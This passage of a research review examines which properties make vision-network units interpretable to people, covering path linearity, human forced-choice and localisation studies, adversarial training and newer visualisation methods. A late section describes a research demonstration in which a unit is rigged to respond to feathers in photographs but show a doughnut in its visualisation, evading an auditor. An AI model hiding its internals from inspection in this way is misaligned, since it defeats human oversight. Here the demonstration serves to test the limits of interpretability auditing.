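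The correlation of 0.43 is between a layer's depth and the average score of its units. If differences between layers make up a quarter of the variance in unit scores, the correlation between a unit's depth and its own score would be 0.43 × √0.25, or about 0.22. Depth would then be a weaker predictor of a unit's interpretability than the early gradient angle appears to be.

Interpretability rises with depth over most of the network, which does not fit the simplicity hypothesis well. Units in later layers should generally be more complicated functions of the pixels, so if that kind of complexity were the main obstacle, interpretability should fall with depth.

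The path-linearity test did not control for depth, but the same result makes this less worrying. If deeper units have larger gradient angles but slightly higher scores, depth would make the correlation between angle and score more positive, and the true effect of linearity would be stronger than it looks. This assumes that scores from visualisations in Inception V1 follow the general pattern, which nobody has shown.

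Wider layers also tended to have higher scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.70 with the data grouped into five bins but only 0.24 without binning. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had expected a relation because a layer with more units has less need to combine several features in one unit. They note that width may be a proxy for something else, such as depth.

More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The correlation between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its average machine score was between −0.5 and −0.6. But networks with quite different accuracies can have similar scores. GoogLeNet classifies 69% of images correctly and has an average score of 0.908, while one version of ResNet-50 classifies 81% correctly and has an average score of 0.901.

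Other studies don't fully agree on how accuracy relates to interpretability. In the human data from nine networks, accuracy was unrelated to scores from natural exemplars, though scores from visualisations seemed to fall as accuracy rose. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses different automated measures, also checked against people's judgments. By those measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, as are vision transformers. The relation may therefore depend on the measure and the networks compared.

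### Interpretability during training

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored the interpretability of its units after each epoch. The untrained network already scored above chance, because many of its units depended strongly on colour. The average score rose to around 0.93 during the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

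They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, which are weakly useful for classification. For example, blue in an image makes a fish more likely. Training then replaces these detectors with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. If so, simplicity and interpretability would both decline within one network after the first epoch.

But the experiment didn't measure simplicity. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel support their explanation with photographs for a handful of units whose scores dropped sharply. These units' top photographs share obvious visual features after the first epoch, but what they share is much less clear by the last. Because the score measures how alike the photographs look, units chosen for a large drop would almost certainly show this change. It isn't evidence of whether the units became more complicated functions.

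The decline is consistent with the simplicity hypothesis but does not test it, because there is at least one other plausible explanation. As the network learns more features, it may have to represent several unrelated ones in each unit, even if every feature is simple. Measuring the gradient angle or Fel and colleagues' feature complexity K after each epoch would help distinguish the explanations.

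### Polysemantic units

Polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated features, could instead explain low scores in general. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its top photographs have no common theme for people to find, even if both features are simple. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that explanations of single neurons can fail for this reason.

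A polysemantic unit doesn't necessarily get a low score. Suppose half the strong references show cats and half show cars, and the correct query shows a cat. A participant can match it to the cats and ignore the cars. The two automated versions of the task treat this case differently. Suppose the query has a similarity of 0.6 to each cat and 0.2 to everything else. The machine interpretability score averages over all the strong references, which gives about 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the weak ones. An earlier method by Klindt and colleagues uses only the most similar reference, which gives 0.6 against 0.2, the same as for a unit that responds only to cats.

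If mixed features cause the low scores, describing a layer's activity using other directions should raise them. Klindt and colleagues tried this in a layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. They grouped similar patterns of activity across the layer and used the centre of each group as a direction. The top images for these directions resembled one another more than those for single units did. The directions also kept their advantage when the queries were less extreme.

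Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity using many directions, only a few of which are active for any given image. The autoencoders made little difference in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many directions as the layer has units raised the average to as much as 0.922.

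This pattern suggests that mixed features are one reason for the lower scores in the ResNet-50 layer. Simplicity could also play a role, because the new directions may be simpler functions of the image than the original units. Neither group measured this. However, a unit can be simple but polysemantic, like the one that outputs the larger of two linear filter responses. A study could separate the two explanations by checking whether path linearity still predicts interpretability among units that respond to only one thing.

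### Answering by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about the human scores. People can sometimes choose correctly in the forced-choice task without knowing what excites a unit. For example, if all the weakly activating references show corn and one of the queries does too, the other query is probably the right answer.

To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, two of the nine networks with human scores. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. If participants needed the strong references, they should then have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials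 on the ResNet-50, and 46 were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials on the transformer, both significantly above chance.

The formula for the machine score shows how this can happen. Suppose both queries have a similarity of 0.30 to the strong references, while the correct query has a similarity of 0.30 to the weak references and the wrong query has 0.40. The predicted probability of a correct answer is still about 0.65. The machine score therefore includes the same shortcut, so the problem can't be detected from its close match with human scores.

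Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable. The raw scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. After they subtract each network's baseline, the transformer scores higher, with about 26 points to the ResNet-50's 23.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Subtracting it puts the transformer ahead, because its score rose from 53.6% to 80% while the ResNet-50's rose from 60% to 83%, but the ResNet-50 also had less room to improve. Suppose people understand a share k of the trials and otherwise do as well as they did in the control. The score is then k + (1 − k)b, where b is the baseline, and solving for k gives about 57% for both networks. The control is good evidence that the ResNet-50's small lead means little, but not that the transformer is easier to interpret.

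Elimination shows some understanding of the unit, because knowing what leaves a unit inactive is part of knowing its function. In Geirhos and colleagues' theory, the observer also gets both the highest and the lowest point. But a person who has learned only "not corn" can't say what the unit responds to, which is usually what researchers want to know.

The main concern for the path-linearity test is that elimination may be easier for some units than others, in which case the human scores would depend partly on how distinctive the weak references are. Geirhos and colleagues measured only paths that raise the activation, so that dependence would probably add noise and weaken their correlation. The size of the effect is unknown, because Colin and colleagues used photographs as references and did not test Inception V1.

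### Locating and describing features

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that have no wrong query to eliminate and applied them to six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, large networks that serve as a starting point for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

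They studied features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units, training one autoencoder on each network's final internal representation. This gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. Using the same 559 images for every network, they found the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of each image, which gave about 6,000 different features in total. Comparing features that do a similar job in each network is fairer than comparing random ones, but the results cover only important features in the last layer.

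Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs mattered. In the localisation task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the description task, they wrote what they thought the feature represented and rated their confidence. After quality checks, Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

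They scored each click against a heatmap for the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel with the mean value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. For example, if m is 0.7 and p is 0.85, the score is 0.75.

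Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a person who clicks on pixels at random would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, or 0.40 when m is 0.7. The value of m tends to be higher for features that are active in only a small area, so random clicking gives lower scores on these features than on those active over a wide area.

The table shows the median scores for the plausibility and agreement of people's descriptions. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, as measured by a CLIP network, which compares text with images. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

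| Network | Learned from | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

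On all three measures, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. Confidence was a poor guide to interpretability, because people were most confident about DINOv2's features even though that network came last in localisation and agreement.

These features come from the end of deep networks, so they are probably complicated functions of the pixels, but people could often point to them in a new photograph. In this way, they are like the dog detector described earlier. Colin and colleagues didn't measure how linear the features are, so their study can't show whether the simpler ones were easier to interpret.

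### Locality and human categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain the differences between the six networks. The strongest predictor was locality, which is high when a feature is active in a small part of the image. They measured it on the heatmaps with

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1),

where x lists the values of the heatmap's n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. The average H for a network correlated with its localisation score at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82.

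Networks whose representations better matched people's broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also tended to be more interpretable. On one set of human similarity judgments, the correlations with the three measures were 0.84, 0.85 and 0.85. On a second set, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, was not significantly related to interpretability. Neither was performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object.

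With only six networks, these correlations are very uncertain. By the approximation used earlier for path linearity, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.99, and one of 0.84 has an interval from 0.09 to 0.98. The lack of a relation with accuracy is also uncertain. The correlation between localisation and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with an interval from −0.93 to 0.54, which easily includes the negative correlation that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found across 835 networks. Colin and colleagues also tested about ten properties against three measures each, so one or two significant results could have appeared by chance. They acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate the effects of properties that occur together.

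Locality may also predict how useful the heatmaps were to participants, rather than how easy the feature is to interpret. It is easier to see where to look when a heatmap has one bright spot than when it is diffuse. This could explain why locality mattered here although contrast did not matter in the forced-choice task, where people saw no heatmaps. The scoring of clicks is a less likely explanation, because random clicks score lower on local features.

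The conflict between locality and contrast may also arise because the studies compared different things. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within a network, while Colin and colleagues compared network averages. For instance, DINOv3's training method encourages local features, and people located its features better than DINOv2's. But the two networks differ in other ways, and within either one the local features might be no easier than the rest. Colin and colleagues could test this directly with their scores for some 6,000 features.

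### Comparing the predictors with path linearity

The next table groups the correlations by what they compare. A correlation across six network averages can be much larger than one across individual units without being better evidence, because averaging removes most of the noise and variation.

| Predictor | What the correlation compares | Correlation with interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early gradient angle | 84 units of one network | −0.36 |
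| Local contrast | Units within each of several networks | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| Sparseness | Units within each of several networks | No reliable relation |
| Machine interpretability score | Units from nine networks | 0.80 |
| Layer depth | Convolutional and linear layers in 835 networks | 0.43 |
| Layer width | Convolutional and linear layers in 835 networks | 0.24 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 835 networks | −0.5 to −0.6 |
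| Locality | Six networks | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Match with broad human categories | Six networks | 0.6 to 0.85 |

The results for depth, width and accuracy use the machine score instead of human answers. Only the first four rows compare units, which is the comparison relevant to the simplicity hypothesis. Among these, the early gradient angle predicted interpretability better than contrast and sparseness but far worse than the machine score. It is the only one of the four that describes the unit's function near its top photographs without using the images from the task. The machine score has an advantage because it is computed from the same references and queries that participants see.

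No other simple property of a unit clearly rivals path linearity as a predictor of interpretability, but the alternatives are weak and path linearity has been shown to work in only one network. Locality and human categories may be better predictors if their correlations also hold within networks. A researcher could compare the candidates directly on the 84 units that Geirhos and colleagues used, by calculating each unit's early gradient angle, depth, locality and machine score from visualisations, and testing which still predict the human scores when the others are held constant. If the gradient angle no longer predicted the human scores once the machine score was included, simplicity would help people mainly by making a unit's visualisations look more like the photographs that activate it.

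## Changing the network or the visualisation method

All of these correlations come from networks that researchers did not alter. The study that comes closest to testing whether simplicity itself helps people compares two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

### The adversarially robust ResNet-50

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, the penalty for wrong answers, on each training photograph x. Adversarial training first looks for the small change δ to the photograph that raises the loss most, and then reduces the loss on the altered photograph. If δ can have any length up to ε, and ε is small, the worst change points along the gradient of the loss, so the network in effect minimises

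loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖.

The second term penalises steepness, which makes the network's output smoother around the training photographs.

The effect on hidden units is less direct. If a unit's activation jumps when a few pixels change slightly, the output can stay stable only if later layers don't pass the jump on, so training should tend to remove it. But the penalty applies only near training photographs, and most of a feature visualisation's path may lie far from them, so the penalty doesn't guarantee the small Lipschitz constant that the theory requires. It also penalises steepness, whereas path linearity measures bending.

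Earlier work had given reason to expect better visualisations from robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) showed that plain gradient ascent produces recognisable images on such networks, but tends to produce speckle on ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues presented the images as evidence and did not test whether people could use them to predict a unit's activation.

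Zimmermann and colleagues ran that test as part of their comparison of networks. With feature visualisations as references, people scored significantly higher on the robust ResNet-50 than on every other network tested except GoogLeNet. They call the gain over the ordinary ResNet-50 substantial. With 84 units per network and a standard deviation of 0.15 between units, a difference would have to be roughly 5 to 7 percentage points to be significant, depending on the correction for multiple comparisons.

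Natural exemplars were far more helpful than visualisations, even for the robust network. With natural exemplars, most differences between the nine networks were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that no training scheme they tested made units more interpretable in general.

The robust network's advantage appears mainly with visualisations, which suggests that robust training improves the pictures rather than making the units easier to understand. If the units were easier to understand, people should also do better on them with photographs. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the pictures may improve because a robust network has fewer adversarial directions, so gradient ascent is less likely to produce speckle.

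Robust training also changes which features a network learns. Suppose two linear filters are equally useful for classification. One has 150,000 weights of size 0.001, and the other has 1,500 weights of size 0.01 and the rest set to zero. If colour values vary independently and by equal amounts, the two filters' outputs vary equally. But an adversary who can change every colour value by 0.01 can shift the first output by 1.5 and the second by only 0.15, so adversarial training would favour the second filter. If people found that filter easier to interpret, the reason would be the feature it detects, because both filters are exactly linear and therefore equally simple as functions.

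Nobody can compare the two ResNets unit by unit, because a channel in one has no counterpart in the other and the 84 units from each are separate random samples. Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy, and lower accuracy goes with higher interpretability across networks. The comparison shows that this kind of training helps people use feature visualisations, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure whether the robust units had straighter paths, so we don't know whether linearity was the cause.

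### Building in smoothness or linearity

Other methods constrain a network's functions more directly, but the evidence for them rarely involves people interpreting units. For example, a 1-Lipschitz network can't change its output by more than the input changes. In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) links this property to explanations that agree better with human reasoning, but the explanations there are heatmaps of the image regions behind a network's decision. A heatmap can match the regions people consider important even if nobody can tell what any hidden unit responds to.

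Fel tested heatmaps with users on realistic tasks and found that they could reveal biases in simpler scenarios but were of little use in complex ones. In the same thesis, networks trained to imitate human explanations became more accurate and used more human-like strategies. This suggests that networks could also be made more interpretable by teaching them to use the features people use, even if those features are complicated functions of the pixels.

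Low-curvature training matches the hypothesis more closely because it penalises changes in the gradient instead of the gradient's length. An affine unit would incur no penalty, however steep it was. Research on this method has concentrated on stable gradients and resistance to adversarial examples, not on how people interpret units.

B-cos networks go in nearly the opposite direction. They replace each weighted sum w·x with

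‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the input and the weights, and the weights have length 1. With B = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, an input at 60° to the weights produces half the output it would otherwise produce, while a perfectly aligned input loses nothing. The unit is less linear but more selective, so strong activations require inputs that resemble its weights. Outward-curving neurons had the same advantage over linear ones. The main evidence for B-cos networks again comes from heatmaps, and there are no forced-choice scores for their units that would show whether selectivity helps people more than linearity does.

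Bilinear layers make units easier to analyse mathematically. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums, (u·x)(v·x), so its gradient, (v·x)u + (u·x)v, is linear in the input. An analyst can tell from the weights which pairs of inputs interact, without running the network. But the polynomial's degree doubles with every layer, so after three layers a unit has degree eight in the pixels. The argument for these layers is based on what analysts can derive from the weights, not on experiments in which people interpret images.

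The best-known human test of an architectural change comes from language models. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a share that is large only for the strongest neurons in the layer. In blinded trials, people could quickly find a clear explanation for about 60% of neurons, up from about 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. The evaluators read text that activated each neuron, but did not see optimised inputs or predict activations.

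The new activation function makes neurons compete, which discourages a layer from spreading a feature over many neurons. Despite its name, it does not make neurons more linear. The result therefore supports the idea that mixed features make neurons hard to interpret, but provides little evidence about linearity. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the network still carried other features in weak activations, where they were harder to see. So an architecture can make the visible part of a unit's behaviour easier to interpret without making the whole network simpler.

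### Better pictures of the same units

Instead of changing the network, researchers can improve the visualisation method. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard method, when applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have. This fault did not appear with older networks such as VGG.

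The MACO method treats an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases. It needs two random transformations, cropping and added noise, whereas the standard method used about ten.

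The algebra for a linear unit shows what this costs. If rₖ is the fixed magnitude of wave k and φₖ its phase, while |Wₖ| and θₖ are the magnitude and phase of the same wave in the unit's weights, then, up to a constant factor,

w·x = Σₖ rₖ |Wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ).

Without the random transformations, the activation is highest when φₖ = θₖ for every wave. The picture then has the phases of the weights but the magnitudes of an average photograph. If the unit responds only to fine stripes, MACO places the stripes correctly but must also include broad patches of light and dark at their usual strength. These patches don't affect the unit, so their positions are arbitrary. A simple limit on the image's length would reproduce the weights exactly. MACO's picture is therefore less faithful for a linear unit, though it may look more natural.

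Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation, and that an informative picture may need to depart from the statistics of photographs. In their own measurements, when they removed cropping and noise, the images activated the chosen unit more than twice as strongly but looked less like photographs of the class.

They tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task, in which people choose between two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. The units came from the output layers of VGG16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and represented 19 classes such as peacocks, broccoli and cowboy boots. Each participant completed 57 trials and saw either four visualisations per unit, all from one method, or none.

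In a pilot study, people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. They recruited 191 people for the main study and analysed answers from 174, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance.

The table shows each condition's advantage over no visualisations, in log-odds. To make the sizes easier to judge, the last column shows them for an assumed accuracy of 60% without visualisations.

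| Visualisations | Advantage in log-odds | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 0.26 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with unimportant areas made transparent | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the standard method, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Each unit's function was the same in every condition, so only the pictures can explain the improvement. The units were output units, which are among the most complicated functions of the pixels in a network. People can evidently benefit from a visualisation even when the function is complicated, at least if the unit represents a familiar object.

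The exclusions complicate the comparison a little, because a person can score well below chance when the visualisations are misleading, and leaving such people out would hide that harm. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps with deeper networks where the standard method fails. But their statistical model assumes that each method's advantage is the same in all three networks, so it can't test that claim. People found the vision transformer significantly harder than the other two networks. On the table's scale, someone who was right 75% of the time on the ResNet-50 would be right about 65% on the transformer.

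### Pictures that don't seek the maximum

Later methods depart further from activation maximisation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images. These real images are photographs of the class for an output unit, or the image patches that most activate the unit for a hidden one.

To compare two spreads of activations, the method sorts the values in each and matches them in order. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for the new image, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for the references. The optimiser pushes 0.9 towards 0.6, 0.2 towards 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0. An image full of repeated dog eyes would have too many high values in an eye channel, so matching the references discourages the repetition common in older visualisations. For hidden units, the method also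 gives less weight to activations that don't contribute to the unit, such as those for grass behind an animal.

In a study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues found that participants rated VITAL's images higher than those of earlier methods and gave descriptions of them that were closer to the correct class. For hidden units, however, participants rated how well each visualisation matched the unit's reference images, and VITAL optimises its images to resemble such references in the network's earlier layers. A high rating therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people learned more about the unit.

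A second study is more relevant because its 42 participants made choices that could be right or wrong. For nine hidden units of a ResNet-50, they chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the standard method. If each method received 126 answers, or three per person, these percentages correspond to 6, 14 and 16 mistakes. Treating the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06 for VITAL against MACO and 0.03 for VITAL against the standard method. The results favour VITAL, but nine units are too few to show how it performs across a network.

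Some of VITAL's advantage may also come from unsuccessful optimisation in the older methods. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images for 90 hidden units with the 50 photographs that most activated each one. A MACO image activated the unit more strongly than one of these photographs only about 26% of the time, compared with 31% for the standard method and 56% for VITAL. The older methods' images therefore usually activated the unit less strongly than the best photographs did. By contrast, Zimmermann and colleagues' search for settings ensured that every visualisation activated its unit at least as strongly as the best photographs.

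Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a sample of plausible ones. They look for the collection of images that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If p(x) is how common an image is in nature and s(x) is its activation, the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

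where β sets how strongly the collection favours high activations. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. With β = 1, the shares become 74%, 20% and 6%. With β = 3, they become 13%, 27% and 60%. Raising β further eventually leaves almost nothing but the strongest images.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. At each step, EnergyDPS also adjusts the image to increase the feature's activation. They applied it to 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3. They tuned all the methods in their comparison to reach similar activations, so that EnergyDPS would not do better merely by activating the features more strongly.

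Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Two AI raters also preferred EnergyDPS. But none of the raters had to predict an activation, so a clear picture of the wrong concept could have received a high rating. Zhou and colleagues warn that using a model of natural images may bias explanations towards natural-looking patterns and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network, which is an old objection to visualisations made with generators.

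None of these studies measured whether the new visualisations help people more than natural exemplars do. That comparison matters most for VITAL because it builds its images from exemplars. For vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) still describes optimised images as less effective than the photographs that most activate a feature.

### What better pictures mean for the hypothesis

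The MACO study shows that a unit's interpretability score depends on the visualisation method as well as the unit's function. Some complicated units may therefore score low only because current methods produce poor pictures of them.

This doesn't refute the simplicity hypothesis, which is about differences between units under the same method. If MACO raised every unit's score by ten percentage points, the correlation between simplicity and interpretability would be unchanged. If it mainly helped units with winding paths, the correlation would shrink, which would suggest that simplicity had mattered because simple units are easier to optimise. Testing this requires gradient angles and human scores for the same units under both methods, which none of these studies provides.

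A visualisation method can also improve the picture by simplifying the function it optimises. The standard method shifts and rotates the image at random, so it maximises the unit's average activation over those transformations. This average is a smoother function than the unit itself. People therefore see the best image for the smoothed function, although the task tests them on the original unit. Smoothness could help people even when nobody changes the network, by leading the optimiser to patterns that also occur in photographs.

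A picture can also get worse while a unit's behaviour on photographs stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an extra term to the output of each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50:

new output = y + ReLU(c(x) + b),

where y is the original output, c(x) is the response of an added filter and b is a negative number. They made b negative enough that the added term is zero for natural images but not for the much stronger activations that feature visualisation produces. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy didn't change at all.

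On a path that starts at a photograph, such a unit has exactly the same gradients as it did before the term was added, until that term becomes active. Its early gradient angle could therefore be just as small, even though its finished visualisation is useless. So near-linearity around photographs does not guarantee a good visualisation, although ordinary training may seldom produce such units.

The robust ResNet-50's higher scores could also come from better pictures, as MACO's did. To test this, researchers could repeat the forced-choice task with MACO visualisations of both the robust and the ordinary network. If the robust network's advantage disappeared, its training had probably done more to make the visualisations easier to optimise than to make the units easier to understand. If the advantage remained and also appeared with natural exemplars, the units themselves would be easier to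 interpret. Measuring their gradient angles would then help show whether linearity was the reason.

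## Whether interpretability studies should favour simpler units

No experiment has yet shown that making a unit simpler makes it easier for people to interpret. The correlation between early path linearity and human scores could still be useful, depending on how researchers use it. They could study simple units first, use linearity to judge how far to trust a unit's visualisation or, most ambitiously, train networks to have simpler units.

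### The case for each policy

The argument for studying simple units first is that researchers don't have time to examine all of Inception V1's roughly seven thousand units closely. If the early gradient angle correlates with the human scores at −0.36 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the most linear quarter of units should score about 7 percentage points above the network's average. If the true correlation is only −0.13, the gain is about 2.5 points. Understanding some units may also help researchers interpret later ones, because a later unit's weights show which earlier units it takes input from.

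However, a researcher who only wants readable units would do better to choose them by the machine interpretability score. This score correlates with human scores at 0.80, so with the same spread of scores its top quarter would gain about 15 points. That correlation comes from natural exemplars and might be lower for visualisations. Still, choosing units by linearity makes most sense when linearity itself is useful, for instance because a nearly linear unit is easier to analyse mathematically.

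Using linearity as a sign of which visualisations to trust has the advantage of excluding no units. Geirhos and colleagues call for a practical way to tell in advance which visualisations an observer will read correctly. The early gradient angle is a candidate, since a computer can calculate it before anyone looks at the picture. People need such an aid because, when they saw visualisations, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

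But a unit with a small angle can still have a misleading visualisation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron whose activation measures how probable an image is as random noise around mid-grey. Nearly all such images look like television static, but the single most probable one is a plain grey square, so that is what the visualisation shows. The gradient always points towards that square, so this unit would rank among the most trustworthy in the network by path linearity.

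The angle also doesn't protect against deliberate deception. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images generated while making a visualisation. The new unit copies an existing feather unit for photographs and a doughnut unit for the generated images. When they manipulated the whole last layer of Inception V1 in this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The early angle would still be that of the feather unit, so an auditor couldn't use it to detect the manipulation.

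The theory most directly supports training networks to have simpler units. Geirhos and colleagues think visualisation could be made reliable either by abandoning activation maximisation or by making much stronger assumptions about the network, such as greater linearity. Their proposal to enforce linearity takes the second approach. Someone who enforced linearity in a network would also know that its units are nearly linear, which they couldn't assume about ordinary units.

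Interpretability studies cannot insist on fully linear units. If every hidden unit were affine in the pixels, the network's final scores would also be weighted sums of pixels, and such a network could not recognise dogs in ordinary photographs. Even exactly affine units are not guaranteed to be interpretable when pixel values are limited. Partial linearity is a realistic goal, but only experiments with people can show how much it helps. Networks trained for smoothness have produced better visualisations, but those results don't isolate the effect of linearity.

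Smoothness doesn't prevent manipulation either. The deception works if a classifier can tell photographs from visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues tested the classifier from their feather circuit on an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which it had not been trained for, and it still separated the two 99.2% of the time.

### Selection bias

The main objection to studying simple units first is that the findings may not hold for the whole network. They hold only if the simple units resemble the others in the relevant respect, but researchers who select units for their simplicity are selecting them because they differ from the others. Leavitt and Morcos argue that single-unit research too often assumes, without checking, that one unit represents the network.

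A larger sample does not remove this bias. Suppose 30% of a network's units are polysemantic, but only 10% of the most linear quarter are. Someone who examines every unit in that quarter and applies the result to the whole network will still understate the share of polysemantic units by a factor of three.

Simple units probably differ from complex ones in ways that matter. Fel and colleagues found that blurred backgrounds were simple features and parts of animals were complex ones, so a study of only the simple features would give the impression that the network classifies animals by their backgrounds. Favouring simple units would also weaken comparisons between networks, because networks differ mainly in the units that are hardest to interpret, and those would be left until later.

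Defenders of the policy can reply that many studies are not meant to describe the whole network. A researcher who wants to know how one circuit detects curves needs the units in that circuit, whether or not they are typical. Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between hand-picked and random channels, but they had not picked the channels for linearity.

The reply works for exploration but not for testing general claims. In an essay on feature visualisation, the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust their methods until the images look intelligible to them, without fixing the procedure in advance. It therefore warns against inferring that a network is intelligible because its visualisations are. Choosing simple units would further filter images that researchers have already tuned for readability.

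### Readable units under ablation

Another objection is based on the assumption that we should study the units that contribute most to the network's performance. Readable units may contribute no more than confusing ones, in which case readability is no reason to study them first.

The best-known evidence comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They ablated one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero for every image, and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. They did this for a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

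They compared each unit's importance with its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 networks, where ablating selective units did less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the input that most activates a single unit, may be misleading.

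This conclusion assumes that selective units are the ones people can interpret, which is doubtful. An edge detector's activation might average 0.5 for dogs and 0.45 for other classes, a selectivity of about 0.05, yet people can easily recognise an edge. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as edges.

Simpler units may matter more to the network than complex ones. Ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and units in early layers tend to be simpler functions of the pixels. This is only a suggestion, because nobody has directly compared units' importance with their path linearity.

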